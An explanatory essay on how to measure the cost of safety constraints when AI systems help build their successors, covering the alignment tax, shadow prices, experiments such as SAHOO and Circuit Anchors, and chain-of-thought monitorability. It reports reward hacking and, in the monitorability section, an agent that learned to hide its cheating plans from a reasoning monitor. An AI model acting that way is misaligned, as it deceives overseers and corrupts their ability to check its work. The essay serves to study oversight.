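# What Safety Constraints Cost When AI Systems Help Build Their Successors: How the Price Is Measured and Why It Matters

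## The self-improvement loop, its safety constraints and the meaning of their cost

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to build the next ones. A coding agent (a model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little help) prepares part of the training code, launches experiments and reads the results, and the improved model then joins in the work. This is a self-improvement loop. It can include people, and for now it does. A within-loop safety constraint is a requirement that applies while the loop runs, before a finished product is ready to release. Examples are a monitor on the training runs and a rule that a person must read new code before it is used. Such constraints usually have a cost, which may be computing power, researchers' hours, calendar days or a slightly less able model. The size of that cost affects whether a company with competitors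 will keep the constraint, so it matters how the cost is measured.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers several claims about this loop. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it only for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of human labour and chips stopped growing. A loop in which AI does part of the work already exists, and safety constraints have a cost in it whether or not a stronger form ever arrives.

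### The loop, step by step

Each turn of the loop begins with a proposal, such as a new kind of training task, a more efficient way of computing something, or a fix for a weakness in the last model. People still do most of the choosing at this step. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents write, according to the usage data behind the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic tested its models' judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to the human's choice in 64 per cent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models'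 suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A constraint at this step closes some lines of research to the agents or requires a person to approve the direction.

The next step is writing the code. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase in May 2026. Constraints at this stage limit which files, networks and passwords an agent can reach, or require a human to review its code. Anthropic already describes human review as a new bottleneck.

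The next stage is training, much of which is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever behaviour earned reward. A task, its tools and its scoring rule make up an RL environment. Developers can seal these environments off from the internet. They can also run a monitor over every training run, which OpenAI has said adds an overhead of about 20 per cent. Finally, they can leave the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, out of the scoring, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

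After training, the developer evaluates what the model can do and how it behaves, and a constraint can require more evidence before work continues. After a security incident involving its agents in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Finally, the developer uses the new model in its research, where a constraint can impose a waiting period or confine the model to a more secure computing environment.

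OpenAI observes that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop. The delay from a safety constraint likewise depends on the step it affects. A two-day check delays the loop by two days if everyone is waiting for that step, but may cause no delay if the step has slack. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a variable called "operational closure", the fraction of a better model's potential gain in research productivity that survives evaluation, integration and training and reaches the next model. Human review and secure execution can lower closure as the volume of work rises. But closure is also low where the agents' output fails its tests or cannot run safely, so a check that catches bad work early might raise closure, which would make the constraint's cost negative.

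### The alignment tax

The older literature calls this kind of cost an alignment tax, or safety tax. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the term's popularity to Paul Christiano, both early writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Yudkowsky was concerned about time, and titled his 2017 essay "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". Christiano discussed the tax in a 2020 talk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* describes two ways of dealing with it, which are to get developers to accept it or to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

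The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, on human demonstrations and human comparisons of its answers. The fine-tuned model followed instructions much better but did worse on some standard benchmarks of question answering and translation. OpenAI then mixed in pretraining data, the text GPT-3 had first learned from, so that the fine-tuning updates also had to preserve the model's skill at predicting text. This recovered most, but not all, of the loss.

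Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, recounts this episode from inside OpenAI and also reports a result that points the other way. On prompts from OpenAI's own users, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to guide it. The tax was therefore positive when measured on the benchmarks but heavily negative when measured by usefulness to customers. Any single figure for the tax depends on what is counted as capability, which the figure alone doesn't show.

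Leike's essay separates three kinds of cost, all of which apply to the self-improvement loop. The first is lower capability at equal resources. Leike proposes measuring it as the extra compute the safer model needs, when in use, to match the original score. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one needs twice the compute, a tax of 100 per cent. (Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent in his second example, where the model produces four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30 per cent.) The second is less work per unit of compute or labour, because the safety effort uses some of both. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost. The third is delay. The alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months, though OpenAI could run it in three by the time Leike wrote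 the essay.

A developer can trade these against one another, for instance by using more compute to recover lost capability, but which matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already distinguished nearly the same three: performance, cost and date. He imagined a race in which the first system past some level of ability improves so fast that it determines the outcome. In that race, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late, whereas the same delay would hardly matter in a slow economic competition.

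Leike argues that AI systems that do safety research can bear a very high tax because they don't have to win customers. If the safety work for each new model would cost 1 per cent of that model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise it to 11 per cent, which a developer could afford. He adds a condition that matters for any loop: the tax on the next generation must not be much higher than on this one, or the taxes compound.

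Most measurements since 2025 have been of the first kind of cost. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) reviews work from 2025 in which safety training damaged reasoning more than other abilities. In that work, a lighter form of fine-tuning, which changes the model only within a small subspace, caused small but measurable losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the pretraining data had a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, since developers are more likely to adopt methods that fit their existing pipeline.

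Young also offers a theory of why the tax varies. A model represents its input as a point in a space of many dimensions, and the theory assumes that safety and a given capability are each a direction in that space. Young defines the tax rate as the squared cosine of the angle between them. At a right angle the rate is zero. At 60 degrees it is a quarter, and training can still achieve about 87 per cent of the greatest possible safety gain (the square root of three quarters) without affecting the capability. If the assumption about directions holds, the part of the tax that arises because a model has too few dimensions should shrink in larger models, while the part that comes from the data itself should remain however large the model.

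All this concerns a single model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the cost in the usual way, as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. This formula leaves out elapsed time, the compute spent on monitors, and the successor that the model will help build. Work on the process of building successors is more recent. *SAHOO* (2026) compares gains in capability with drift from the original goals over repeated rounds of self-improvement, and OpenAI has begun to publish how safety restrictions change the use of compute in its research.

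### The measure and the counterfactual run

For a process, the natural measure is a ratio:

cost = 1 − (progress with the constraint ÷ progress without it), at equal resources.

Progress here has to mean the gain since a common starting point. Suppose two versions of a research programme both begin with a model that scores 150 on some capability index. After a year, the unconstrained version has reached 164 and the constrained one 162.6. The gains are 14 and 12.6 points, so the constraint reduced the year's progress by 10 per cent. Dividing the final scores instead would give a reduction of less than 1 per cent, and that figure would change if the index had a different zero point.

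The other half of the comparison is the counterfactual run, the same process with the same resources but without the constraint. This half is harder to obtain, partly because a developer would have to duplicate far more than a training run. Most within-loop constraints slow down experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs took only about 10 per cent. The developer also considers the run without the constraint too dangerous to make.

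Even if a developer ran the loop both with and without the constraint, the two versions would be using different models after the first turn. Later differences could then come from the constraint or from chance, and a single pair of runs would not be enough to separate the two. The unconstrained version might also look better than it was because of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking raises scores without raising ability, so if a constraint suppresses it, the formula counts the loss of false progress as a cost.

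Holding resources equal is also hard, because a lab that restricts one project moves staff and compute to others. An evaluator who looks only at the restricted project then overstates the loss, while one who looks only at total compute in use may see no loss.

Without a counterfactual run, companies rely on weaker evidence. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have with no AI at all. Respondents had to imagine the case without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cites findings by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that developers can overestimate such gains. OpenAI instead tracks the number of experiments per active researcher over time, which reached a record in August 2026. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, so it is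 unclear how much of the increase came from the agents and how much from the extra chips.

Another difficulty with comparisons over time is that nobody knows the normal pace very well. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress (how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls) across the whole of model development, and one is 3.5-fold a year while another is tenfold. A constraint that cut the growth rate of a tenfold process by a tenth would leave it at about 7.9-fold, well inside that range. They find no public data on the compute that labs use to run models for their own research. An outsider has little chance of detecting a 10 per cent slowdown in published trends, and even a developer with full records would need several comparable periods.

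### The shadow price

The ratio above measures the cost of a constraint as a whole. A developer deciding whether to loosen a constraint slightly needs the shadow price, which is how much more output one small unit of loosening would bring. The term comes from constrained optimisation, and a small invented example shows how it works.

A lab has 100 units of compute. It spends *x* units on experiments with its newest model and *y* on older models, and both uses have diminishing returns:

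progress = 4√*x* + 3√*y*, with *x* + *y* = 100.

Without a safety constraint, the lab puts 64 units of compute into the newest model and 36 into the older ones, and progress is 32 + 18 = 50. Another unit would then add a quarter of a point in either use, so moving compute from one to the other would not increase progress.

Now a safety rule caps experiments with the newest model at 36 units, perhaps because only that much of the lab's compute is secure enough. The lab moves the other 28 units to older models, and progress is 24 + 24 = 48, which is 4 per cent lower than without the rule. If the 28 units had stood idle, progress would have been 24 + 18 = 42, or 16 per cent lower. Moving the compute to older models avoids three quarters of the loss in this example, so a cost figure means little unless we know how the displaced compute was used.

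If the cap rises slightly above 36, each extra unit of compute adds 4 ÷ (2 × 6), or 0.333, points of progress through the newest model and loses 3 ÷ (2 × 8), or 0.188, through the older ones. The difference, about 0.146 points per unit of compute, is the shadow price. It falls to zero at a cap of 64, where the rule no longer binds. At a cap of 16 it rises to about 0.34, and the total cost rises to 13 per cent.

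The first units of a constraint cause almost no loss and the last ones cause much more, so a rule that looks ruinous when applied strictly may do little harm at three quarters of its strength. The shadow price is also a bad guide to the total loss, because it measures only the effect of the last unit. Multiplying the shadow price of 0.146 by the 28 displaced units gives 4.1 points, about twice the 2 points the lab actually lost.

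### Lag and rate cost

So far we have expressed the cost as a share of one period's progress. Over several periods, the same share can mean two very different things, depending on where the growth comes from.

Take first a lab whose capability depends on its compute, and whose compute grows at a rate *g* because investors and customers keep paying for more. The growth comes from outside the loop. At time *t* the lab has *C*·exp(*gt*). A constraint takes a constant share τ of it and leaves (1 − τ)·*C*·exp(*gt*). The constrained lab arrives at any given level later than it otherwise would, by a lag *L* that satisfies

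(1 − τ)·exp(*g*(*t* + *L*)) = exp(*gt*), and so *L* = −ln(1 − τ) ÷ *g*.

The lag does not depend on time. With τ at 10 per cent and compute growing fivefold a year (*g* = ln 5, about 1.61), it is about 24 days. Slower growth makes it longer. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the stock of chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the same τ gives a lag of 32 days. These figures, like those in the rest of the derivation, are illustrations and do not estimate any real constraint.

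Now suppose that growth depends only on the loop's own output, so that better models alone produce the next improvement. Capability *A* grows at the rate *g* without the constraint and at (1 − τ)·*g* with it. At time *t* the constrained lab has the capability that the unconstrained lab had at (1 − τ)·*t*, so it lags by τ·*t*, which this time does not depend on *g*. A 10 per cent loss puts the lab about 36 days behind after one year and 73 after two. The constraint therefore imposes a rate cost, meaning that the gap keeps growing for as long as the constraint lasts.

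The fixed lag and the rate cost are easy to confuse at the start. After three months, the fixed lag has caused its full 24 days of delay, while the rate cost has caused only nine. The rate cost overtakes the fixed lag after about eight months, so a developer who measured both over a single quarter would wrongly conclude that the rate cost was the less serious of the two.

Which case applies is partly an empirical question, and the model of Cunningham and colleagues helps to answer it. The model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The relevant elasticity is how strongly new algorithmic improvements respond to the existing level of algorithmic efficiency, counting every path from one to the other, including through more capable AI researchers. If this elasticity is above one, progress accelerates even without growth in outside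 inputs. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, as in the rate-cost example. If it is below one, growth fades unless outside inputs keep rising.

In the last of these cases, if outside inputs grow at a rate *n* and a constraint takes a share τ of each period's research output, the lag grows for a while and then settles at −ln(1 − τ) ÷ *n*, the same form as before. The shortfall in algorithmic efficiency is larger than τ, however, because the loop works on its own reduced output. With an elasticity of one half and outside inputs that grow fivefold a year, a 10 per cent loss still ends as a lag of 24 days, but efficiency on any given date is 19 per cent lower (0.9 squared is 0.81). The effect of one constraint can therefore look quite different as a lag in days than as a shortfall in capability, even when both measurements are correct.

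The loop currently seems to be below the threshold at which acceleration would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively put that threshold at a 15 per cent rise in AI research productivity for each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate of the actual rise since coding agents arrived is about 9 per cent. They stress how uncertain both numbers are and see signs that the return is rising. If they are right, a constraint that takes a steady share of research output mostly causes a lag today, but the same constraint could later slow the rate of progress even if nobody changes it.

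The effect of a constraint depends on its kind as well as on the state of the loop. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics, which is above one when an improvement in research ability generates enough further improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. A constraint that only takes compute away slows everything down but, in his basic model, doesn't change this number. One that stops good results from reaching the next model lowers closure, which lowers the number. A waiting period lengthens the cycle instead, and in a self-amplifying loop with plenty of compute, the speed of amplification is inversely proportional to the cycle's length. Adding one month to a six-month cycle would then slow amplification by a seventh, and the developer could not recover that speed by adding chips.

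Burtsev's simulations also show that the effect of feedback grows over time. In one scenario, the loop is always too weak to amplify itself, but it still brings an illustrative first capability threshold forward by 2.7 years and a second, higher threshold by about 22, compared with a baseline without feedback. Burtsev chose the parameters to show the mechanism, so these figures are not estimates of real timelines. The difference between the thresholds comes from compounding. For the same reason, most of the delay from any constraint that weakens the feedback falls on later models, and a measurement that stops at the next model misses it.

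## A small self-improvement experiment run under constraints

A small self-improvement loop on an open model, unlike a company's whole research programme, is cheap enough to run both with and without a safety constraint, so it should be easier to measure how much the constraint limits the model's improvement. *SAHOO*, which Subramanyam Sahoo and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, describes a loop of this size with built-in safeguards and a ratio meant to capture the trade-off between capability and alignment. The ratio does not measure how much the safeguards limit improvement, and the reason shows what an experiment would need to measure it.

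In this work, "self-improvement" means only that a system repeatedly prompts a model to improve its answers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, answers a question. The system scores the answer and uses the scores to write a new prompt for a better answer. This loop never changes the model's weights or builds a successor. It can run up to 20 times on each of 189 tasks: 63 Python programming problems, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions.

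### The safeguards

The Goal Drift Index measures how far the current answer has moved from the first one. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

drift index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional.

The semantic part compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. It is half of one minus the cosine between them, which gives 0 for identical meanings and 0.5 for unrelated ones. The lexical part compares how often each word appears. The structural part compares features such as length and the presence of code blocks, and the distributional part compares recent answers as a group with the early ones. Sahoo and colleagues used a small calibration set, in which people had labelled answers as drifted or not, to fit the weights of the four parts and to set the threshold of 0.44 above which the loop stops. With those weights, an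 answer with values of 0.25, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on the four parts would score 0.35, which is below the threshold.

The index measures change, so it counts even a good revision as drift, such as when a model replaces a broken program with a working one. The human labels affect only the weights and the threshold, so they can't fully remove this weakness.

Each answer must also pass a list of yes-or-no checks. For instance, code must be valid Python and use only permitted libraries, and answers to factual questions must not contain fabrications or sound overconfident. If an answer fails a check, the next prompt includes the failure and an instruction to fix it. A model that learns of its syntax error will probably write better code, so this part of the constraint might improve performance.

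The loop stops on a task as soon as one of five things happens:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, which counts as convergence
- the drift index passes its threshold
- an answer fails every check
- the estimated risk of regression becomes too high
- the loop reaches its maximum number of cycles.

To estimate the risk of regression, the system fits a straight line to past quality scores, predicts the next one and calculates the probability that it will fall more than a set margin below the best so far. Suppose the best score is 0.80, the margin 0.05, the prediction 0.78 and the standard deviation 0.03. A regression would then be a score below 0.75, which is one standard deviation below the prediction and has a probability of about 16 per cent. That risk of 0.16 is below the threshold of 0.803, so the loop would continue.

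### The gains and the ratio

The Capability Alignment Ratio divides the improvement so far by the drift so far:

ratio = (current quality − initial quality) ÷ drift index.

A high ratio means the model improved a lot for each unit of drift. The last column below shows this ratio, calculated from the mean gain and mean drift in each domain.

| Domain | Initial quality | Final quality | Gain | Mean drift index | Reported ratio | Ratio from the means |
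|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0.671 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 0.599 | 0.07 |

The model broke no constraints in code or mathematics. It had 170 violations in truthfulness, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence.

The reported ratios don't follow from the formula, and the discrepancy is too large for the difference between a mean of ratios and a ratio of means to explain. For truthfulness, the ratio averages 0.599 with a standard deviation of 0.138, and drift averages 0.354 with a standard deviation of 0.118. The gain on each task is the product of its ratio and its drift. The reported mean gain is 0.026, but if all the figures refer to the same cycle, it must be at least 0.599 × 0.354 − 0.138 × 0.118, or about 0.196, however ratio and drift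 vary together across tasks.

The formula makes the cost for truthfulness look far higher than the reported ratios do. That cost is higher than the cost for code mostly because truthfulness improved less. Its gain was about a fifth as large as the gain in code, while its drift was only 11 per cent higher.

Sahoo and colleagues also find that later cycles produce more drift per unit of capability gain than early ones. The cumulative ratio starts near 1, falls to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and stays there. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles. I would put more weight on the initial fall than on any continuing rise in drift per unit of gain, because a flat cumulative ratio means that later gains come with about as much drift as the average gain before them. Even the initial fall may be partly an artefact, since the distributional part of the index needs a store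 of earlier answers before it can register much.

### The missing arm

All these gains come from runs with the safeguards on. Sahoo and colleagues call the comparison with an unmonitored loop "implicit" and expect such a loop to drift more, but they did not run one. The cost formula divides progress with the constraint by progress without it, and the experiment provides only the first number, which is 0.123 on code. The results therefore don't show whether the safeguards slowed progress or sped it up. They would have reduced progress by 12 per cent if the loop without safeguards had gained 0.140, and increased it by 12 per cent if that loop had gained 0.110.

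A stopping rule that never applies does not limit improvement, so it matters how often the safeguards cut a run short. The paper's convergence figures, which would help show this, are inconsistent. One sentence gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5 per cent and 173 of 189, which is 91.5 per cent. The results table has 91.0 per cent. If 173 tasks converged, no safety rule ended those runs, and the safeguards could have slowed them only through the wording of the prompts. If only 52 did, most runs ended for some other reason and may have missed later gains.

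The remaining 16 tasks don't settle the matter. They reach the cycle limit in one passage, but in another they cross a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, which should have stopped them. One task also supposedly regressed 117 times in at most 20 cycles. The total of 3,780 cycles equals 189 times 20, as if no run had stopped early. The calibration set has six tasks in one place and 18 in another. The overall pattern of large gains in code and small ones in truthfulness may well hold, but nobody could use these figures to calculate how much the safety constraints reduced improvement.

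Other experiments include a second arm, but the comparison may address a different question. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that have changed themselves through experience with agents that have not. The changed agents completed 47.2 per cent of test tasks against 35.7 per cent, but they also had 1,105 safety failures against 833, in 3,435 attempts each. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) collects similar findings and treats it as an open question whether a loop can stay safe across cycles with no human input. These findings are evidence of how much safety a loop can lose, which is a reason to want constraints, but they don't measure how much progress a constraint takes away.

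Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) ran the right comparison in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. In their loops, the model trains on data it generates itself, so its weights change. Without a constraint, three small models went from refusing 96–99 per cent of harmful requests to refusing roughly 70–75 per cent after 500 training steps. To prevent this, they identified the internal features that drive refusals, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, and added a training penalty for changes in how strongly those features respond.

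For Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, the capability score after 500 steps was 64.72 without the constraint and 64.58 with it, while the safety score rose from 69.85 to 98.47. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B after 5,000 steps, the capability scores were 45.82 and 45.37. The losses of 0.14 and 0.45 points need to be measured as shares of the capability gain, but Liu and colleagues give no starting scores alongside these results. If the loop had raised the larger model's score by five points, the loss would be 3 per cent of the gain, and if it had raised the score by one point, 14 per cent.

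There are no error bars either, so the smaller difference could easily be noise. The safety score of 69.85 also appears for a different model, which might be a copying error. The constraint also makes models refuse more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues chose a strength that kept such refusals below 18 per cent, but a reasoning score doesn't measure that loss. Their comparison still shows that the choice of method matters, because penalising unsafe answers with a separate reward model protected safety less well and reduced the capability gains more.

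### How a paired run would find the price

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller template. In its loop, a language model repeatedly edits a small program that must have permission before it acts. The edits are usually meant to make the program use fewer resources. One tempting shortcut is to reuse an old permission instead of checking again, which becomes unsafe once someone revokes that permission.

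Their main study has 288 matched blocks. All arms in a block have the same starting program, workload and editing model, but their rules for editing, testing and keeping programs differ. Hidden tests, which never influence the choice of program, measure the results. The statistical analysis treats each block as one observation because later generations inherit code from earlier ones and so are not independent.

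The final programs were all correct and cost on average over 43 per cent less to run than the originals, whether under full testing or under a rule that falls back to an older program that still passes. Those savings were made under constraint, so the amount lost to the constraint is the difference between them and the savings in the matched arm with lighter testing. Only savings on correctly completed work should count as progress, because a program can also cut its running costs by skipping a necessary permission check.

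Testing also uses resources. In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules partway through. Requiring programs to pass the new tests before use reduced unsafe final programs from 22 of 72 to none, but increased test runs by 23 per cent. The extra testing matters less the more often each program is used. If testing takes the resources of two batches of work and the improved program saves 0.4 of a batch each time, the savings offset the testing after five batches.

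The same design would suit Sahoo's loop. Qwen3-8B would answer each question once, and two arms would start from that answer. In one, the safeguards would work as before. In the other, the system would still record drift and failed checks but would not mention them in prompts or stop runs because of them. Both arms would have the same convergence rule and the same total compute, including any used for monitoring. Hidden tests would score the final answers. A third arm, with the checks in the prompts but no safety stops, would separate the benefit of the feedback from the loss caused by stopping early.

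Sixty-three tasks per domain would be too few. Gains on code had a standard deviation of 0.089 across tasks, and if the constraints reduced the average gain by 10 per cent, the two arms would differ by only 0.0123. If gains in the two arms were unrelated, an experimenter would need about 820 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But both arms start from the same task and first answer, so their gains should tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.8, about 165 tasks would be enough. Repeating each run would reduce the number further, since the model's answers vary by chance.

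### Whether geometry explains the cost of truthfulness

Young's geometric theory might let us predict the safety tax before running any experiments. In this theory, the tax rate depends on the angle between safety and a capability. When several capabilities are involved, they span a subspace, and the rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto it.

The theory also describes the best available trade-offs. If *B* is the largest change that training may make to the representation and α is the angle, then

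greatest safety gain = capability change × cos α + sin α × √(*B*² − capability change²).

If *B* = 1 and the angle is 60 degrees, the greatest safety gain with capability held fixed is 0.87. The full gain of 1 comes with a capability *increase* of 0.5, because the two directions partly align. At 120 degrees, the gain with capability held fixed is still 0.87, but reaching 1 now means losing 0.5 of capability. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases, since squaring removes the sign of the cosine. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability interact, but only the sign shows whether the full safety gain raises or lowers capability. Young allows for a negative tax in a separate result, but we can't identify one from the rate alone.

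In truthful answering, the capability (accurate answers) and the constraint (no fabrication) are nearly the same goal. The angle between them should be small and the rate close to its maximum, yet progress on one should help the other. The theory allows truthful answering to have a higher rate than coding, but that alone doesn't explain a cost. To get one, we have to assume that revision mainly makes answers more fluent and that fluency points away from truth. Sahoo and colleagues suspect such a tension and may be right, but the theory takes the directions as given, and someone free to choose them afterwards could fit almost any result.

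A simpler explanation is that code gives better feedback. Tests show whether a program works, and a model can often find a bug by rereading its code. Rereading an answer about history does not supply a fact the model never learned. This would explain the experiment's result, a much smaller gain with almost the same drift. The geometric theory does not account for how much room for improvement a task offers.

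The theory's assumptions also fit this loop badly. It requires safety and capability to correspond at least approximately to straight directions, and it holds only for small changes to a model. Young notes that larger changes may rotate the directions. In a loop that trains the model, small changes add up, so an angle measured before the first cycle could be wrong by the tenth. Sahoo's loop does no training, so the loops that Liu and colleagues ran would be a better test. We would expect the small capability losses they found if refusal features overlap little with reasoning, but they did not measure the angles. An experimenter could measure the angles first, predict which abilities will suffer, run both arms, and measure the angles again after each round of training.

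## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

One safety constraint on reinforcement learning is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward, which OpenAI tries to do. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that a model rewarded only for outcomes has no direct incentive to hide a bad aim in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a chance of finding it. He calls this kind of monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work.

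Suppose a grader reads the model's reasoning and lowers the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat. Training can then raise the reward by teaching the model either to stop cheating or to keep cheating without writing the plan down, and the grader can't tell which has happened.

The rule protects only the reasoning a model needs to write down. Pachocki notes that a harmful tendency that doesn't depend on written reasoning may never appear there. He also says the rule affected OpenAI's products. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users because it expected that showing it would eventually create pressure to supervise it. A secondary aim was to stop other companies from training their own models on the text. Because OpenAI also had this commercial reason, whatever it lost by showing users less is hard to attribute to safety alone.

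### What a developer gives up

The most direct loss is a training signal. A long chain of thought often shows where a solution went wrong, so a grader could penalise that step instead of just the wrong final answer. It could also penalise a plan to cheat that the final answer doesn't reveal. A developer that follows the rule uses this information only for monitoring.

Readable reasoning also takes compute, because a model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer could save some of that compute by rewarding shorter reasoning, without judging what it says. But limits on length give a model an incentive to reason less, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out, and a monitor then has less to read.

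The third possible loss is a more efficient architecture. In a technique called recurrent depth, a model processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. This lets it do more computation per token, but the extra computation produces no text. A developer that wants a full written record has to limit the technique or do without it, even if it would make the model better for the same money.

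These losses come from different decisions, and a developer could accept some and refuse others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommended that developers consider how each development decision affects monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it can see. The 41 signatories included researchers from competing labs, which matters because a developer that gives up a cheaper method loses less if its competitors give it up too.

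### The experiment behind the term

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the name for this price. The researchers first tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps detect misbehavior. During one training run, a reasoning model had learned two shortcuts that let it pass coding tests without solving the tasks. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95 per cent of these cases when it read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

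Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training. They rewarded one coding agent for test results alone, and another for test results with a penalty whenever the monitor found reward hacking in its reasoning. With a little of this pressure, the penalised agent became both more capable and better behaved than the other. With too much, it learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought while still hacking the reward at a significant rate. Because it is hard to tell when this has begun, they concluded that developers may need to accept a "monitorability tax" by not applying strong pressure to the reasoning.

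The tax in this sense is the real improvement that light pressure would have brought. The experiment is unusual in showing both the improvement a developer gives up and the damage it avoids. Under heavy pressure the monitor misses some hacks, so a developer who relied on its reports would overestimate the tax.

In shadow-price terms, a first small loosening of the rule seems to bring a benefit, while the harm comes later and out of sight. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for such a loosening. Pachocki describes a rule against supervising the reasoning process, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid applying "strong" optimisation pressure directly to it, which would permit weak pressure.

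A little evidence on weak pressure comes from accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained on chains of thought by mistake. OpenAI investigated its mistake and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, examined that conclusion in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and found that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of his added concern. This fits Baker's result that the amount of pressure matters, but it doesn't show developers how much is safe, because nobody chose the amount in advance.

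### Measuring how readable the reasoning is

To know what the rule achieves, a developer has to measure monitorability, and until late 2025 there was no standard way to do that. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in *Monitoring Monitorability*, released in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method uses 13 evaluations of three types, in 24 environments.

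Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation and test whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. For example, the experimenter adds a hint to a question and asks the monitor whether the model used it. Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to use the model's reasoning or actions to predict a feature of the result that the experimenter can reliably check, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task's tests.

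Plain accuracy would be a poor score for such a monitor. If a model cheats in 2 per cent of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98 per cent of the time. Guan and colleagues use a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of true cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it leaves alone.

A monitor that flags 90 per cent of cheating runs and 5 per cent of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

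In an intervention evaluation, the model's behaviour may have causes other than the intervention, so the measure adjusts for the share that the intervention explains. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 20 per cent of samples without a hint and in 80 per cent with one. The hint raises the rate by 60 points, so it accounts for 60 of every 80 such answers, or 75 per cent. A good monitor should not attribute the other 25 per cent to the hint.

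The measure doesn't require a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can follow it. This makes the constraint cheaper than requiring a complete record, since a developer doesn't have to pay for text that gives a monitor no new information.

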